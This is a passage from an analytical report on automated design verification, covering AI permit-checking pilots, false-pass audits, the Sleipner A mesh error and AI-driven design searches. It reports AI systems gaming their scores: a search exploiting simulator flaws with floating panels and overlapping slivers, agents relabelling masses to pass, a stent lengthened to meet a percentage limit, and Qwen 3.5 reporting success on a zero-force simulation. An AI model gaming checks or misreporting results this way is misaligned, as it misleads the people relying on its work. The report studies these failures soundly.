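The Eaton and Palisades fires, which began on 7 January 2025, affected about 12,000 homes in and around Los Angeles. California's governor then announced a plan-checking tool from Archistar, a Sydney company. In Cal OES's *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*, county supervisor Kathryn Barger said the tool had "the potential to save homeowners valuable time".

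LA County (2025) opened its pilot in July 2025 to owners of fire-damaged single-family homes in Altadena and Sunset Mesa. The City of Los Angeles tested its own version, and the Mayor's Office said applicants could still use the existing process. In September 2025, the Los Angeles City Council (2025) voted 13 to 1 for a committee report on a pilot of AI pre-screening for permit applications.

Applicants upload PDF drawings, so homeowners don't have to pay for a building model. But the software first has to recognise rooms, windows and dimensions in two-dimensional drawings, the format that had hampered BP-Expert. To check glazing, for example, it matches rooms on the floor plan with windows on the elevations (drawings of the outside walls).

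The zoning rules are complicated because they come in layers. In a video transcript published as Archistar's *How the world designs, approves, and builds for the future* (2026), county planner Glenn Kam lists four sets of standards that apply in Altadena. LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), a set of workshop slides, also lists building-code checks, such as those for smoke alarms, room sizes, stairways and attic ventilation. The tool does not cover structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, so a clean report does not show that the roof beams are strong enough.

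Some checks also depend on the dimensions of houses that the fire destroyed. A "like-for-like" rebuild, which qualifies for faster approval, may exceed the old house's height, floor area or footprint by at most 10%. Gordon (2025), writing for Archistar, explains that many of the original plans were hand-drawn and the old height is sometimes unknown. If the lot has no permit history, Archistar's staff take the height from mapping data. Suppose the old house was 5.0 m high, so the limit is 5.5 m, but the mapping data give 5.3 m. The calculated limit is then 5.83 m, and a new house 5.7 m high would wrongly pass.

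People do much of the work behind the reports. Archistar's Los Angeles team of six had processed nearly 200 submissions in about ten weeks by late September 2025. Each plan went through three human reviews at the company before a public planner saw it, and staff settled unclear cases themselves or referred them to Sydney. A passing report could take six hours to process. An error rate for these reports would measure the software and its reviewers together, so it would not show how well the software would perform with fewer people.

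City and county staff then review the plans again. LA County's slides for a March 2026 workshop, *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), still describe the tool as a pilot for fire rebuilds. On its recovery website, the county invites "early adopters" and tells them their plans help train the AI model.

### Promised and measured time savings

Archistar's claims are much larger than the results that public officials have reported. In its slides at the county workshop, Archistar promised to cut permit time from 12 months to one to two months, or to instant approval in cities that allow it. Archistar's *AI Plan Review Platform* claims up to 55% fewer review cycles and a "first submission quality" of 90%, a figure that means little without a definition of quality. LA County lists time savings as a benefit in its March slides but gives no number.

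Kam gave the most specific estimate from an official, saying the tool could "potentially" let him clear a plan in five or six days instead of ten to twelve. This is one planner's estimate in a promotional video, and it doesn't include the wait for the report. Gordon puts that wait at less than a week, but LA County tells applicants to allow up to 10 business days.

The table shows the estimated effect of the wait, assuming that Kam's figures are working days per review. The estimate uses their midpoints of 11 and 5.5 days and ignores the time needed to revise a design. An applicant whose plan contains a violation needs two county reviews without the tool, or two reports and one county review with it.

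| Plan | Without PreCheck | Each report takes 5 days | Each report takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 11 days | 10.5 days | 15.5 days |
| One violation, which PreCheck finds | 22 days | 15.5 days | 25.5 days |

If the reports are slow, the applicant waits longer in both cases, even though the planner spends less time on the plan. The county could truthfully report a lower workload while homeowners saw no improvement. Comparing average permit times before and after the launch would not show whether automated checking helped applicants, because early adopters may have simpler projects or more careful architects.

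### Estonia's 47 checks

Estonia has a national online register for building permits, and in 2024 it added a service that accepts and checks building models. In a talk in May 2026, Raitviir (2026), in *From Documents to Digital Public Infrastructure*, described 47 automated checks on housing, fire safety and accessibility. Raitviir is head of digital construction in Tallinn, the capital. The checks work in three ways:

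- **Recorded properties:** the software compares areas, heights and widths with limits that depend on the building's use. Exceptions cover cases such as sloped roofs.
- **Connections:** it builds a network of the rooms, doors and lifts, and tests whether people can reach the flats by lift.
- **Small cubes:** it divides the space into cubes to test whether stairs and ramps have enough headroom and where people could fall without a barrier.

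The third method works only if the designer has labelled stairs and ramps correctly. The headroom check could miss a ramp modelled as an ordinary floor slab.

Raitviir distinguishes false alarms, in which the software reports errors that don't exist, from false passes, in which it misses real ones. He calls false passes much more dangerous and attributes most of them to missing data. He gives no rate for either. Removing the false alarms would require complicated exceptions, so for now they create extra work for permit specialists, who make every decision.

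Use of the service is very low. Municipalities had issued four permits based on building models, and about five more were in process. By comparison, one official interviewed for *Lost in Regulations* (Peet, Pikas and Ruus, 2025) worked in a municipality that receives more than 2,000 permit applications a year. Raitviir's explanations for the low use include design programs that don't export all the necessary data to IFC and laws that people interpret differently.

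In an independent assessment, Peet and colleagues at Tallinn University of Technology describe the service as still in beta testing in April 2025, although Raitviir dates its launch to 2024. They criticise it for not selecting rules to suit the project, so applicants must already know which regulations apply. Raitviir later describes some checks as depending on the building's use, so this may have improved.

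ARCHER gives separate verdicts for missing data and for human judgement, and none of these public systems has a published equivalent. The European research project CHEK comes closer. According to buildingSMART, its applicants and municipalities use the same rule engine, which returns "pass", "fail" or "discussable".

### Seattle's test on old applications

The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (SDCI) tested CivCheck, a commercial tool, on historical permit applications before letting applicants use it. The vendor's employees entered the applications, and city staff viewed and verified the results. About 40 employees had access, and at least 14 took an active part. The tests ran from April to August 2025, and the analysis and report took until June 2026. According to SDCI, a known limitation is that automated pre-screening can't check every code for all building types.

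Seattle DJC's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reports that a new AI tool, probably CivCheck, is 87% accurate in finding missing application material and 92% accurate in assessing compliance. These are the only accuracy figures for any tool in this section, but the false-pass rate can't be calculated from them. If 100 of 1,000 checks concern real violations, a tool that is 92% accurate could find all 100 or as few as 20.

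City staff can test a code-checking tool on old applications by comparing its results with the corrections that reviewers requested at the time. If they check only the violations the tool reports, they will measure its false alarms but not its misses. A test lasting a few months also can't show how much work it takes to keep the rules up to date.

### Keeping the rules up to date

A rule library must be updated whenever the law changes, which can happen quickly. The City of Los Angeles first had Archistar encode the zoning rules from an emergency order for like-for-like rebuilds. A later order required a new version, released in September 2025. Archistar encodes the rules and works with the city to verify the tool and plan updates.

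Estonia commissioned its own system instead of buying a commercial platform. According to Raitviir, this gives the country more control and makes it less dependent on one vendor, but the system could stagnate without stable political support and funding. Each of the 47 checks may also need revision, at further cost, when a law, the IFC format or the required model data change.

Some rules are also hard to locate. Peet and colleagues found that Estonian construction law consists mainly of general principles, while most of the objective criteria are scattered across standards and guidelines. Singapore's agencies are looking for rules they could harmonise, which would leave fewer variants to maintain. According to Gordon, patterns in failed checks sometimes show that a clause's wording confuses architects, and cities may then revise it.

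Every update can introduce new errors, so an error rate measured for one version may not apply to the next. This is a particular concern in Los Angeles, where the company keeps training the model on submitted plans.

### What an audit of accepted plans would add

Permit offices can count submissions, time their reviews and track maintenance costs without special studies. Measuring false passes requires an audit, because nobody receives a report when the software misses a violation. Reviewers who haven't seen the software's results would check a random sample of the items it passed.

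Suppose a tool makes 1,000 checks and reports 60 violations, of which 50 are real. Auditors examine 300 of the 940 passes and find three violations, or 1%. The full set of passes then contains about 9.4 violations, and the false-pass rate is

9.4 / (50 + 9.4) = 16%

The same audit thus indicates that 99% of the passes are correct but that the tool misses about one violation in six. This false-pass rate is imprecise because the audit found only three violations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 35%.

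The official documents on CORENET X, the Los Angeles tool and Estonia's checks contain no audit for missed violations, though an unpublished one may exist. The county's slides include the question of how staff check Archistar's accuracy but give no results. Estonia's four permits are too few for an audit to reveal much. Even if auditors found no missed violation in any of them, the true share of permits with one could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

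An easier first step would be to record every violation a planner finds in an item the software passed. The count would be a minimum, because planners can miss violations too, especially if they look less closely at items already marked as compliant.

An audit also needs a reliable judgment to compare with the software's. One official told Peet and colleagues that identical projects submitted to two Estonian municipalities would get substantially different outcomes. If reviewers disagree that much, a single reviewer's verdict can't establish whether the software made a mistake. At least two people would have to review each sampled plan independently and settle their differences before comparing their result with the software's.

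## Case reports: designs that passed a faulty analysis

A case report can trace how a false pass happened, which adds to the count an audit can provide. When the verifier is a finite-element analysis, the software may solve its equations inaccurately, or it may accurately solve equations that describe a different part from the one people will build. Simulation specialists call checking the solution "verification" and checking that the equations suit the real object "validation".

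### Correct solutions to the wrong problem

A finer mesh would not correct any of the errors in the table. The beam is the 6 m IPE 240 from the first section, loaded at 15 kN per metre unless the table lists a different load.

| Error | Model | Result of the analysis | Actual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong supports | Beam with clamped ends, although it only rests on its supports | Sags 6 mm | Sags 31 mm |
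| Missing load case | Roof weighing 0.3 kN/m², checked under snow only | Strong enough | Wind suction of 0.8 kN/m² lifts it off unless bolts hold it down |
| Unsuitable material law | Beam under 20 kN per metre, made of steel that never yields | Sags 41 mm | Yields through its full depth and collapses |
| Omitted failure mode | Steel rod 1 m long and 10 mm thick, compressed by 5 kN, checked for stress only | 64 MPa, far below the yield strength | Buckles at about 1 kN |

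The solver's arithmetic can be exact in all four cases. Clamping the ends of the beam in the model divides its sag by exactly five, so a design that fails by 7 mm seems to pass by a wide margin.

Wrong equations can be hard to spot. *Numerical assessment of shear force redistribution in beam-slab systems* (2025) describes floor models in which the beam elements account for shear deformation but the slab elements don't. Both theories are standard, but they are incompatible, and the calculated shear forces in the beams were too low in all cases.

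### One wall on five meshes

*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a benchmark problem from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, shows how much the mesh can affect a result. It simplifies a concrete wall from the Sleipner A platform, whose loss is described below, to a 5 m beam fixed at both ends under uniform water pressure. At a pressure of 1 N/m², each metre of wall height carries 5 N. By symmetry, each end supports half of this load, so the shear force there, which tends to slice the wall off its support, is exactly 2.5 N. The shear force falls linearly to zero at the middle.

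NAFEMS used a simple type of element that calculates stress only at its centre. If the element is rectangular, the shear force at that point is exact. But the centre of the last element is some distance from the end of the wall, where the force is greatest. With n elements along half the wall, an engineer who takes the value from the last element gets

2.5 × (1 − 1/(2n))

| Elements along half the wall | Distance from the end to the last element's centre | Shear force there | Error at the end |
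|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 m | 1.25 N | −50% |
| 2 | 0.63 m | 1.88 N | −25% |
| 4 | 0.31 m | 2.19 N | −12.5% |
| 8 | 0.16 m | 2.34 N | −6% |
| 16 | 0.08 m | 2.42 N | −3% |

Halving the element size halves the error, so comparing two meshes would reveal the problem. An engineer who knows that the force varies linearly can also get the right answer from the coarsest mesh, by extending a straight line from zero at the middle through 1.25 N at the quarter point to 2.5 N at the end. The forces at the nodes give the exact answer on every mesh.

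Bending was harder to calculate. With two elements along each edge, the stresses a quarter of the way along the wall gave a bending moment of 0.087 Nm, a third of the correct 0.260 Nm. NAFEMS needed 32 elements along each edge to bring the error below 5%. When the rectangular elements were replaced with skewed ones, like those in the Sleipner model, even the shear force at an element's centre was wrong by about 48%. Using that value as the greatest shear force in the wall gave an error of about 62%.

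Refining the mesh doesn't help at a perfectly sharp inner corner, where the stress in an elastic model is infinite. For a right-angled corner, theory predicts the calculated peak rises by about 37% each time the element size is halved. A peak of 100 MPa on the first mesh becomes 137, 188 and then 258 MPa, so the part meets a 235 MPa limit on the first three meshes and fails on the fourth. Engineers can instead model the slight rounding of a real corner, or check the total force across the section.

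### The sinking of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform that Norwegian Contractors was building near Stavanger for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. Engineers prepared the mesh and conventional software solved the equations, so AI played no part in the design.

The concrete base was 110 m high and had 24 hollow cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. The cells had 32 triangular gaps between them, called tricells. These were open at the top and filled with seawater as the base went down, so their walls had to resist the difference between the seawater's pressure and the lower pressure inside the cells. According to Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the pressure would be greatest before the platform reached the gas field, because the builders had to lower the base about 20 m deeper than it would later stand in order to fit the deck.

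Workers were lowering the base of the Sleipner platform in a fjord on 23 August 1991 when people on board heard a loud bang at 05.49. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that almost 1,000 tonnes of water per minute flowed into one of the shafts, far more than the pumps could remove. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The base sank after about 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. Collins and colleagues value the structure at 180 million US dollars and the total loss at about 700 million.

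Only rubble remained of the Sleipner structure, so the investigators relied on calculations, witness accounts and tests. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil's team examined 24 other possible causes before concluding that a tricell wall next to the shaft had cracked. Norwegian Contractors later had eight full-size sections tested, and the tests confirmed the cause.

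### Four elements across a wall

The engineers had divided the structure into 23,000 elements. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) draws on internal reports and interviews with the engineers to describe how the mesh in the tricells became coarser during the design. At first, six elements spanned each wall. The team found that the walls were too long for their thickness. Thicker walls would have added weight to a structure that had to float, so the engineers filled the sharp corners of the tricells with concrete, which shortened the walls. In the model, a triangular element now occupied each corner, leaving only four elements for each wall.

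Some of these elements were skewed, with angles 13 or 26 degrees away from a right angle. According to the handbook the team used, results are generally good for skews up to 45 degrees.

*The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform* (Barry, 2013), a student paper based on earlier accounts, adds that the analysis gave one stress value per element. The engineers used a parabola to extend these values to the end of the wall, although the shear force varies linearly. Statoil's team found that the calculated shear forces were 53% of the correct values, a shortfall of 47%. NAFEMS puts the shortfall at about 45%, and Wackers puts it at 43%.

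### The missing steel

Concrete cracks easily under tension, so walls with high shear forces usually contain stirrups, steel bars that run through the thickness of the wall and hold it together if it cracks. The lower parts of the tricell walls had stirrups 12 mm thick, but these stopped just below where the wall failed. Higher up, the corner relied on a T-headed bar, a straight bar about 1 m long with a steel plate at each end. The crack ran around the end of this bar and through the wall.

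Norwegian Contractors found cracks in tricell corners in the 1970s while building the Statfjord A platform. Its engineers solved the problem with bars shaped like bicycle handlebars, and the first drawings for Sleipner A still showed them. The T-headed bars were easier to place, and the company had some left over from an earlier platform. Earlier bases for deeper water also had closed tricells, with valves that let the builders reduce the pressure inside.

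After the accident, the engineering firm Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, which had designed the reinforcement, hired Collins and Vecchio to study the wall. Their software allowed for cracking, which the original elastic analysis had not. Its first run predicted failure under 62 m of water, close to the estimated 65 m at which the wall broke. The wall had to withstand 70 m, or 105 m with the intended safety factor of 1.5. Continuing the stirrups upwards or making the T-headed bars half a metre longer would each have raised the limit by about 20 m. Either change would probably have kept the base afloat that day, but with a safety factor of only about 1.2.

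### Two errors, each large enough to hide the weakness

The engineers also overestimated the wall's strength because they used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code that overstated how much compression strengthened the wall. The formula predicted failure at 120 m. Collins and colleagues trace it to American rules that were still in force in 2000. The code check was a hard verifier, but it passed a wall it should have rejected.

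A rough calculation for 70 m of water, which assumes that the shear force is proportional to depth, shows how the two errors combined:

| Shear force | Strength | Calculated safety factor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Actual, failing at 65 m | 0.93 |
| 53% of correct | Actual | 1.75 |
| Correct | Code formula, failing at 120 m | 1.71 |
| 53% of correct | Code formula | 3.2 |

With either error alone, the wall would still have seemed to exceed the required 1.5, so a better mesh would not have been enough. Statoil's team also concluded that correct forces would not have led to a correct design, but for a different reason, which was that nobody had done the separate detailed analysis the joint needed. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) also attributes the accident to two simultaneous errors, but identifies the second as the reinforcement detail.

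These accounts come from parties with something at stake. In its findings, Statoil blamed its contractor, while Collins and Vecchio, who worked for the firm that had designed the reinforcement, found fault with the code as well. The full-scale tests are the best evidence that the wall was too weak.

### Checks that did not reach the wall

The design software tested several thousand places on the structure against several hundred load cases and listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. The list omitted the ends of the tricell walls because the software calculated too low a force and too high a strength there. A manual check could have caught the error, but the engineers checked only the places on the list.

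Other checks came closer to catching the error. In October 1988, the firm Olav Olsen raised the issue of the skewed elements, mainly because they would mean two weeks of extra work. Veritec, the outside reviewer, expressed concern about long, narrow elements, but it saw only the documents that Statoil selected. Two consultants then reviewed all the irregular elements in the model and recommended changing some in the domes on top of the cells. The team left those in the tricells as they were. Someone also proposed a minimum amount of steel at every level, regardless of the analysis. The team rejected the idea because steel added cost and weight, and because they trusted the calculations.

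Wackers concludes from this history that there was "NO ERROR" in the design work, because the engineers followed the rules and their own experience, and investigators could identify the mistakes only in hindsight. His account is the best explanation of why the wall passed so many reviews, though it depends heavily on the engineers' own version of events. It doesn't show that the mistake was impossible to detect beforehand, because the shear force at the end of the wall could be calculated without a finite-element model.

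That calculation fits on one line. Under 70 m of seawater the pressure is about 700 kPa. With NAFEMS's simplified wall, the shear force is

2.5 m × 700 kPa = 1,750 kN per metre of height

The computer's figure would have been about 930 kN, or 53% of the correct value. An engineer who compared the two values would have had to explain the difference.

Correcting the software would have taken too long, so the designers of the replacement used the slide-rule methods of the first such platforms. By the time new computer results were available, they had designed the whole base by hand, and the builders had finished most of it. The new base received its deck in April 1993. According to Lindberg, in *Sleipner A GBS*, it contained much more steel than the one it replaced, and gas production began that August, in time for the original delivery date.

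### Solar panels without supports

In the Sleipner case, nobody was searching for a wall that the analysis would misjudge, but *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes an automated search that repeatedly found designs its analysis misjudged. The goal was to arrange solar panels to collect as much energy as possible on one summer day in Boston. Upright panels can catch much of the low morning and evening sun that a flat panel wastes.

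The search uses a language model to rewrite a short program that generates the panels as a list of triangles. A simulator calculates their energy yield, and the search builds on the programs that score well. For every six minutes of daylight, the simulator divides the panels into small cells and follows a line from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the line hits another panel, the cell is in shadow. The simulator also follows one reflection of the light. The language model could not edit this calculation.

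The first search found designs with about four times the yield of a flat panel. Some panels in these designs floated unsupported near the top of the permitted space so that light could pass underneath. The light calculation may have been accurate, but the score contained no requirement for support.

Brenner and colleagues used a coding agent, together with a human expert, to examine the results and repair the scoring. Their repair for floating panels works like this:

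1. Mark every panel that touches the ground.
2. Mark every panel that shares a corner point with a marked panel, and repeat until no more can be added.
3. Count the marked panels. If the structure has 20 panels and only 17 have marks, three are floating, and the design receives a heavy penalty.

This check removes the impossible designs but tests only whether the panels are connected. A large panel hanging from a single corner would pass, even though a strong wind might tear it off.

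### Slivers that cast no shadow

With the support check in place, the search again found high-scoring designs, which contained slivers less than a millimetre wide and panels stacked almost on top of one another. The simulator missed a panel when the gap was that small, so simulated light passed through solid material and the panels below collected it again. If 100 W of light falls on two stacked panels and the simulator treats both as fully lit, it counts up to 200 W.

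In this case, the intended equations were suitable but the numerical solution was wrong, probably because ray tracers commonly ignore hits very close to a ray's starting point. They do this so that rounding errors don't make a panel shade itself. The paper describes the fix only as "overlap penalties". Checking the total energy could also expose large errors, because a structure can't absorb more sunlight than crosses its outline.

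In a third kind of exploit, the search placed panels outside the permitted space, where nothing shaded them. The simulator now scores such designs as zero.

### What was left after the repairs

The comparison for the repaired simulator is an open cube that Marco Bernardi and colleagues published in 2012. The cube has panels on its floor and four walls, so its panel area is five times its footprint.

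| Design | Permitted panel area, relative to footprint | Energy in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012 mWh |
| Roof on two walls | 3 | 2,012 mWh |
| Open cube, designed by people | 5 | 2,265 mWh |
| South-facing cavity with a dividing wall | 5 | 2,331 mWh |
| Tilted grid | 20 | 2,314 mWh |

With the same panel area, the best new design beat the cube by 2.9%. The design with three times the footprint is arguably more useful, because it collects 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area.

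A margin of 2.9% is small for a simulator that had needed several repairs, and the paper reports no repeat with smaller cells or shorter time steps. The margin also covers only direct sunlight on a single day near midsummer. The text limits the height to 10 m, but the instructions to the language model set the limit at 20 m, which is the height an open cube on a 20 m base needs. Panels of that size would also produce hundreds of kilowatt-hours a day, not about two watt-hours.

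The search failed to find the best design for the tilted grid, since the rules for the grid also allowed the better design with less area. Brenner and colleagues instead suggest that packing in more panels reaches a physical limit because the panels shade one another.

### An accidental error and a search that finds errors

An error in the analysis is more likely to mislead an automated search than an engineer who considers one design. Suppose a flaw makes one design in 100 look much better than it is. An engineer who picks a single design for reasons unrelated to the flaw has a 1% chance of picking one of these. A search that tries 200 independent designs, the number of candidates in two of the solar searches, has an 87% chance of trying at least one, and the optimiser's curse makes it likely to keep that design.

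Sleipner A's engineers also trimmed the walls as far as the analysis allowed, specifying some outer walls at 490 mm instead of 500 mm. They chose filled corners because the calculation then came out right. Wackers calls the result failure through optimisation. But the engineers compared a few options and judged each one by experience as well as by the numbers, whereas the solar search used only its score. Such a search moves toward any design that scores higher, much as the agents in Hephaestus-CCX corrected mass labels when that was all a pass required.

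The solar exploits were easier to recognise than the error in the tricell wall. A floating panel is obvious in a picture, and a yield four times that of a flat panel is suspicious. The tricell wall looked like those of earlier platforms, and no result stood out. A search could also find errors that are this hard to notice, and patching only the exploits that people notice would leave them in place. The hand calculation for the tricell wall is a more general safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the mesh or on anyone having seen the error before.

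### Why cases do not give a rate

Sleipner A was the twelfth base of its type from Norwegian Contractors, but one loss in twelve does not measure how often the analyses were wrong. The Norwegian Petroleum Museum reports that the base of the Draugen platform, then under construction, contained the same error. Shell, which owned Draugen, stopped work for about three months and commissioned independent analyses. Without the sinking, the error might have gone unnoticed until the Draugen base failed, or forever if it never met a severe enough load. The engineers of Gullfaks C, an earlier platform, had used similar skewed elements in its domes, and it is not among the failures.

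Analysis errors tend to be reported only if a structure fails or someone has a reason to recheck the analysis. Errors in parts with generous safety margins are especially likely to go unreported.

The solar study has a similar gap, since Brenner and colleagues describe the exploits that reached the top of the ranking but not how many other candidates contained floating panels or slivers. Researchers also have less reason to write about searches that produce no exploits. Estimating how often a faulty analysis passes a bad design would require a random audit, like the one described for permit software.

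## Independent re-analysis and physical tests of generated designs

An independent check of a generated design can be a slower simulation, a simulation that covers more of the part's use, or a test of a real part. The table lists this section's main examples.

| Design | What proposed it | Strongest check |
|---|---|---|
| Car tailgate | Diffusion model trained on existing designs | FEA in place of a surrogate |
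| Stent | Language model | Fuller simulation of an earlier version |
| Telescope bracket | Topology optimisation | Vibration and load tests |
| Four rockets | Language model with engineers | Flight |

### A tailgate from a diffusion model

In *Generative AI-Driven Parametric Design Optimization Framework for Vehicle Closure Systems*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked on a tailgate derived from a Hyundai production model. With experts' help, they chose 13 of about 130 CAD parameters, such as rear window width, and set a permitted range for each. A program then tried 200 combinations of values. The CAD software could not rebuild the tailgate for five of them and the structural analysis failed for six more, which left 189 usable designs.

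The team trained surrogate models to predict mass and the largest displacement under a twisting load. On 38 test designs, the average error was 0.03% for mass and 5.8% for displacement. They also trained a diffusion model to generate new sets of the 13 dimensions, and used the surrogates to steer it towards light, stiff designs. They then rebuilt selected designs in the original CAD model and ran FEA on them. The table lists three of these designs, with the changes FEA calculated relative to the original tailgate.

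| Design | Surrogate's error in mass | Surrogate's error in displacement | Change in mass | Change in displacement | Change in peak stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.01% | 20.5% | −10.3% | −32.8% | −20.4% |
| Balanced | 0.03% | 0.1% | −7.1% | −29.4% | −17.9% |
| Stiffest | 0.07% | 3.4% | −1.6% | −37.3% | −31.1% |

The 20.5% error is more than three times the average in the earlier test, and it occurred for a tailgate lighter than any in the surrogate's training data. The tailgate was stiffer than predicted, so the error was harmless. An error of the same size in the other direction could have made a tailgate that was too flexible appear stiff enough.

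The search had no surrogate for stress, so it did not apply the stress limit. FEA showed that two of the selected designs, both near the lightest end of the range, exceeded the limit by less than 2%. The others passed, but the paper doesn't state how many there were, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

The CAD software rebuilt every selected design, and FEA ran on all of them. Lee and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee the same result for other designs, because their generator had learned only from designs that had already passed both steps. Its training data excluded the 11 failed combinations, although every dimension in them was within its permitted range. A new combination could fail in the same way, so they still consider a rebuild and FEA necessary for each final design.

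They also compared the diffusion model with NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm. The diffusion model found better trade-offs between mass and displacement up to about 700 surrogate evaluations, and NSGA-II did better beyond that. This comparison favours the diffusion model because it doesn't count the surrogate calls used to guide each design, about 50 at the published settings. Surrogate calls also take little compute, so an engineer could let NSGA-II run for longer.

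The final check used the same FEA set-up that had produced the training data, with a single load case. It therefore tests the surrogates but not whether the loads and mesh suit a real tailgate. The paper's conclusion also mistakenly gives the largest reduction in displacement as 10.3%, which is the figure for mass. The correct figure is 37.3%.

### Redesigning a stent in 15 simulations

The stent study, *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, included a check with a different simulation. A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel open. Doctors squeeze, or crimp, it onto a balloon, move it to the narrow spot and inflate the balloon. The study's stent is a magnesium tube cut into five rings of zigzag struts, which open at 60 bends, called crowns, as the stent expands. Magnesium alloys stretch much less before they break than the metals in permanent stents, so the goal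 was to reduce the strain in the crowns.

GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values in the CAD model. It had a budget of 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. The score was

Q = 90th percentile of the strain in the 60 crowns

where a crown's strain is the average of its five most strained elements. Only six crowns exceed Q, so lowering it requires improving nearly all of the worst ones. The new stent also had to hold the vessel as wide open as the original, shorten no more as it expanded, and use no more metal.

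The agent's best design lowered Q by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, for about 19 US dollars in model fees. Three quarters of this reduction came from the first round of three designs. The figure of 1,650 values overstates the number of separate decisions, because most designs used only two or three crown shapes, which take 27 to 40 values to describe. Compared with the original, the best design has wider tips on most crowns and straight legs that are a fifth longer.

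The researchers measured how much of a gain could come from the mesh alone. They made the struts of four designs 0.001 mm thinner, which should hardly matter, then built and meshed them again. All four scored worse, by 0.0008 to 0.0031. These had been the best designs of their runs, so this is a small example of the optimiser's curse. The 32% gain is more than ten times larger than these changes, so it can't have come from the mesh alone. The margin on the stent's inner diameter is less certain, because it was 0.003 mm and rebuilding a design typically changes the diameter by 0.005 mm. However, the best design still met every limit when the team rebuilt it.

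### The fuller simulation

The model that scored the designs covered only the expansion and the slight springback afterwards. A slower model, which Steglich and Besson had developed for the same stent, covers the whole process from crimping to release and calculates how damage builds up in the metal. Steglich ran this slower model, which the agent had not been given, on the original stent (17 hours) and on one redesign (39 hours).

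The redesign came from earlier pilot sessions, when the researchers were still developing the system. It had lowered Q by 25% in the simple model. Nobody ran the 32% design through the fuller model.

| Result in the fuller model | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile of crown strain | – | 14% lower |
| Strain in the worst crown | – | 24% lower |
| Voids at the most damaged spot, full expansion | 3.4% | 1.2% (63% lower before rounding) |
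| Stent diameter at which that spot starts to fail | 15.2 mm | 16.1 mm |
| Share of the metal past the failure threshold | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Force needed for crimping | – | about 16% higher |

A little over half of the predicted reduction in strain remained. The two models differ in several ways, including the magnesium alloy they represent, so the loss can't be attributed to any one difference. Damage at the worst spot fell by much more than the strain did, but the redesign spreads the strain over more metal, and a larger share of that metal passed the threshold at which tiny voids start to merge.

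The fuller model also showed that neighbouring crown tips in the redesign touched when the stent was fully crimped. The simple model could not show this problem because it left out crimping. The 32% design comes from the same simple model and could have similar problems.

The 63% reduction in damage also doesn't mean that the redesign is safe. The fuller model used ZX10, the alloy that had accumulated damage fastest in Steglich and Besson's study. In this alloy, both versions start to fail before the stent is halfway through its expansion from about 10 to 23 mm. The comparison supports the claim that the redesign is better than the original, but it used only simulations, with no physical test of either stent.

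### Shuffled results

A language model might propose good changes from general knowledge without using the simulation results. To test this, the researchers replayed the run up to a certain point and let the agent continue, twice with the real results and twice with results they had shuffled between similar crowns.

After the first round, the agent had to predict which crowns in its next designs would be most strained. With the real results, 12 of its 18 choices were among the five crowns the simulation had found most strained. With the shuffled results, only one was, while 14 were among the five the shuffled numbers showed as worst.

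In a second test, just before the best design, the agent aimed its changes at the crowns that were actually under most strain in both continuations with real results. It did not do so in either continuation with shuffled results. However, it did not move its main reinforcement to the falsely labelled crowns, and two continuations per condition are too few to measure the size of the effect. The test supports the claim that the agent used the results and suggests that errors in them would mislead it.

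The agent's first idea came from general knowledge. In a pilot session, GPT-6 Astra proposed much the same change with and without the table of crown strains. When the researchers removed the physical description and left only numbers, GPT-6 Astra moved a link away from one of the artificial supports that hold the stent in place in the simulation. This avoided a quirk of the simulation but did not improve the stent, which shortened 66% more.

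### Tosca and the effect of a coarse mesh

The researchers also ran Tosca, a commercial program that improves a shape by moving points on its surface, on the same original stent and allowed it 15 simulations. Tosca lowered Q by 10% by its third simulation but did not lower it further. The peak stress on the surfaces it could move, which Tosca was set to reduce, kept falling and ended 39% below its starting value. Meanwhile, strain built up in small areas that Tosca could not change under this set-up.

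The comparison doesn't show that Tosca is unable to solve the problem. The researchers chose its settings, and its set-up didn't include the limits on diameter and shortening. They accept that an expert might do better with another set-up. Starting from a simple redesign that GPT-6 Astra had produced in a single reply, Tosca reached a Q 20% below the original's.

To check that they were using Tosca properly, the researchers also ran its demonstration problem, a plate with a hole. On Tosca's mesh, which has 16 elements around a quarter of the hole, Tosca's best design had a peak stress of 95.5 MPa. On a mesh with 96 elements, the peak was 109.4 MPa, because the coarse mesh had missed the effect of a sharp step in the edge. Language models that used the same coarse mesh also got results that were 4 to 10% too favourable. When the researchers compared all the designs on the fine mesh, seven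 of the ten language-model runs beat Tosca.

A finer mesh can also remove almost all of a gain. On a small test problem with one crown and four adjustable values, a conventional optimiser called COBYLA reduced the peak strain by 4.8% in one run. On a mesh 1.5 times finer, the reduction was 0.4%.

### Simulations that people still set up

People wrote the stent simulation, the score and the limits. In early trials, GPT-6 Astra sometimes made the stent longer, which reduces its percentage shortening without any real improvement, so the team set the limit on shortening in millimetres.

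In a separate test, six language models had to set up a whole study from a plain description. The task was to find the best shape for a bar under tension, a problem with a known answer. Five of the models produced a correct set-up in 10 of their 11 sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine. In three others, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured something else, such as one with a pulling force of zero, and reported success.

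The stent method has other limits. Someone has to define the adjustable values for each new part, and the stent work used only one language model, in two runs. The original stent was an openly published research design, which may have left more room for improvement than a current commercial stent would.

### NASA's brackets and the meaning of "generative design"

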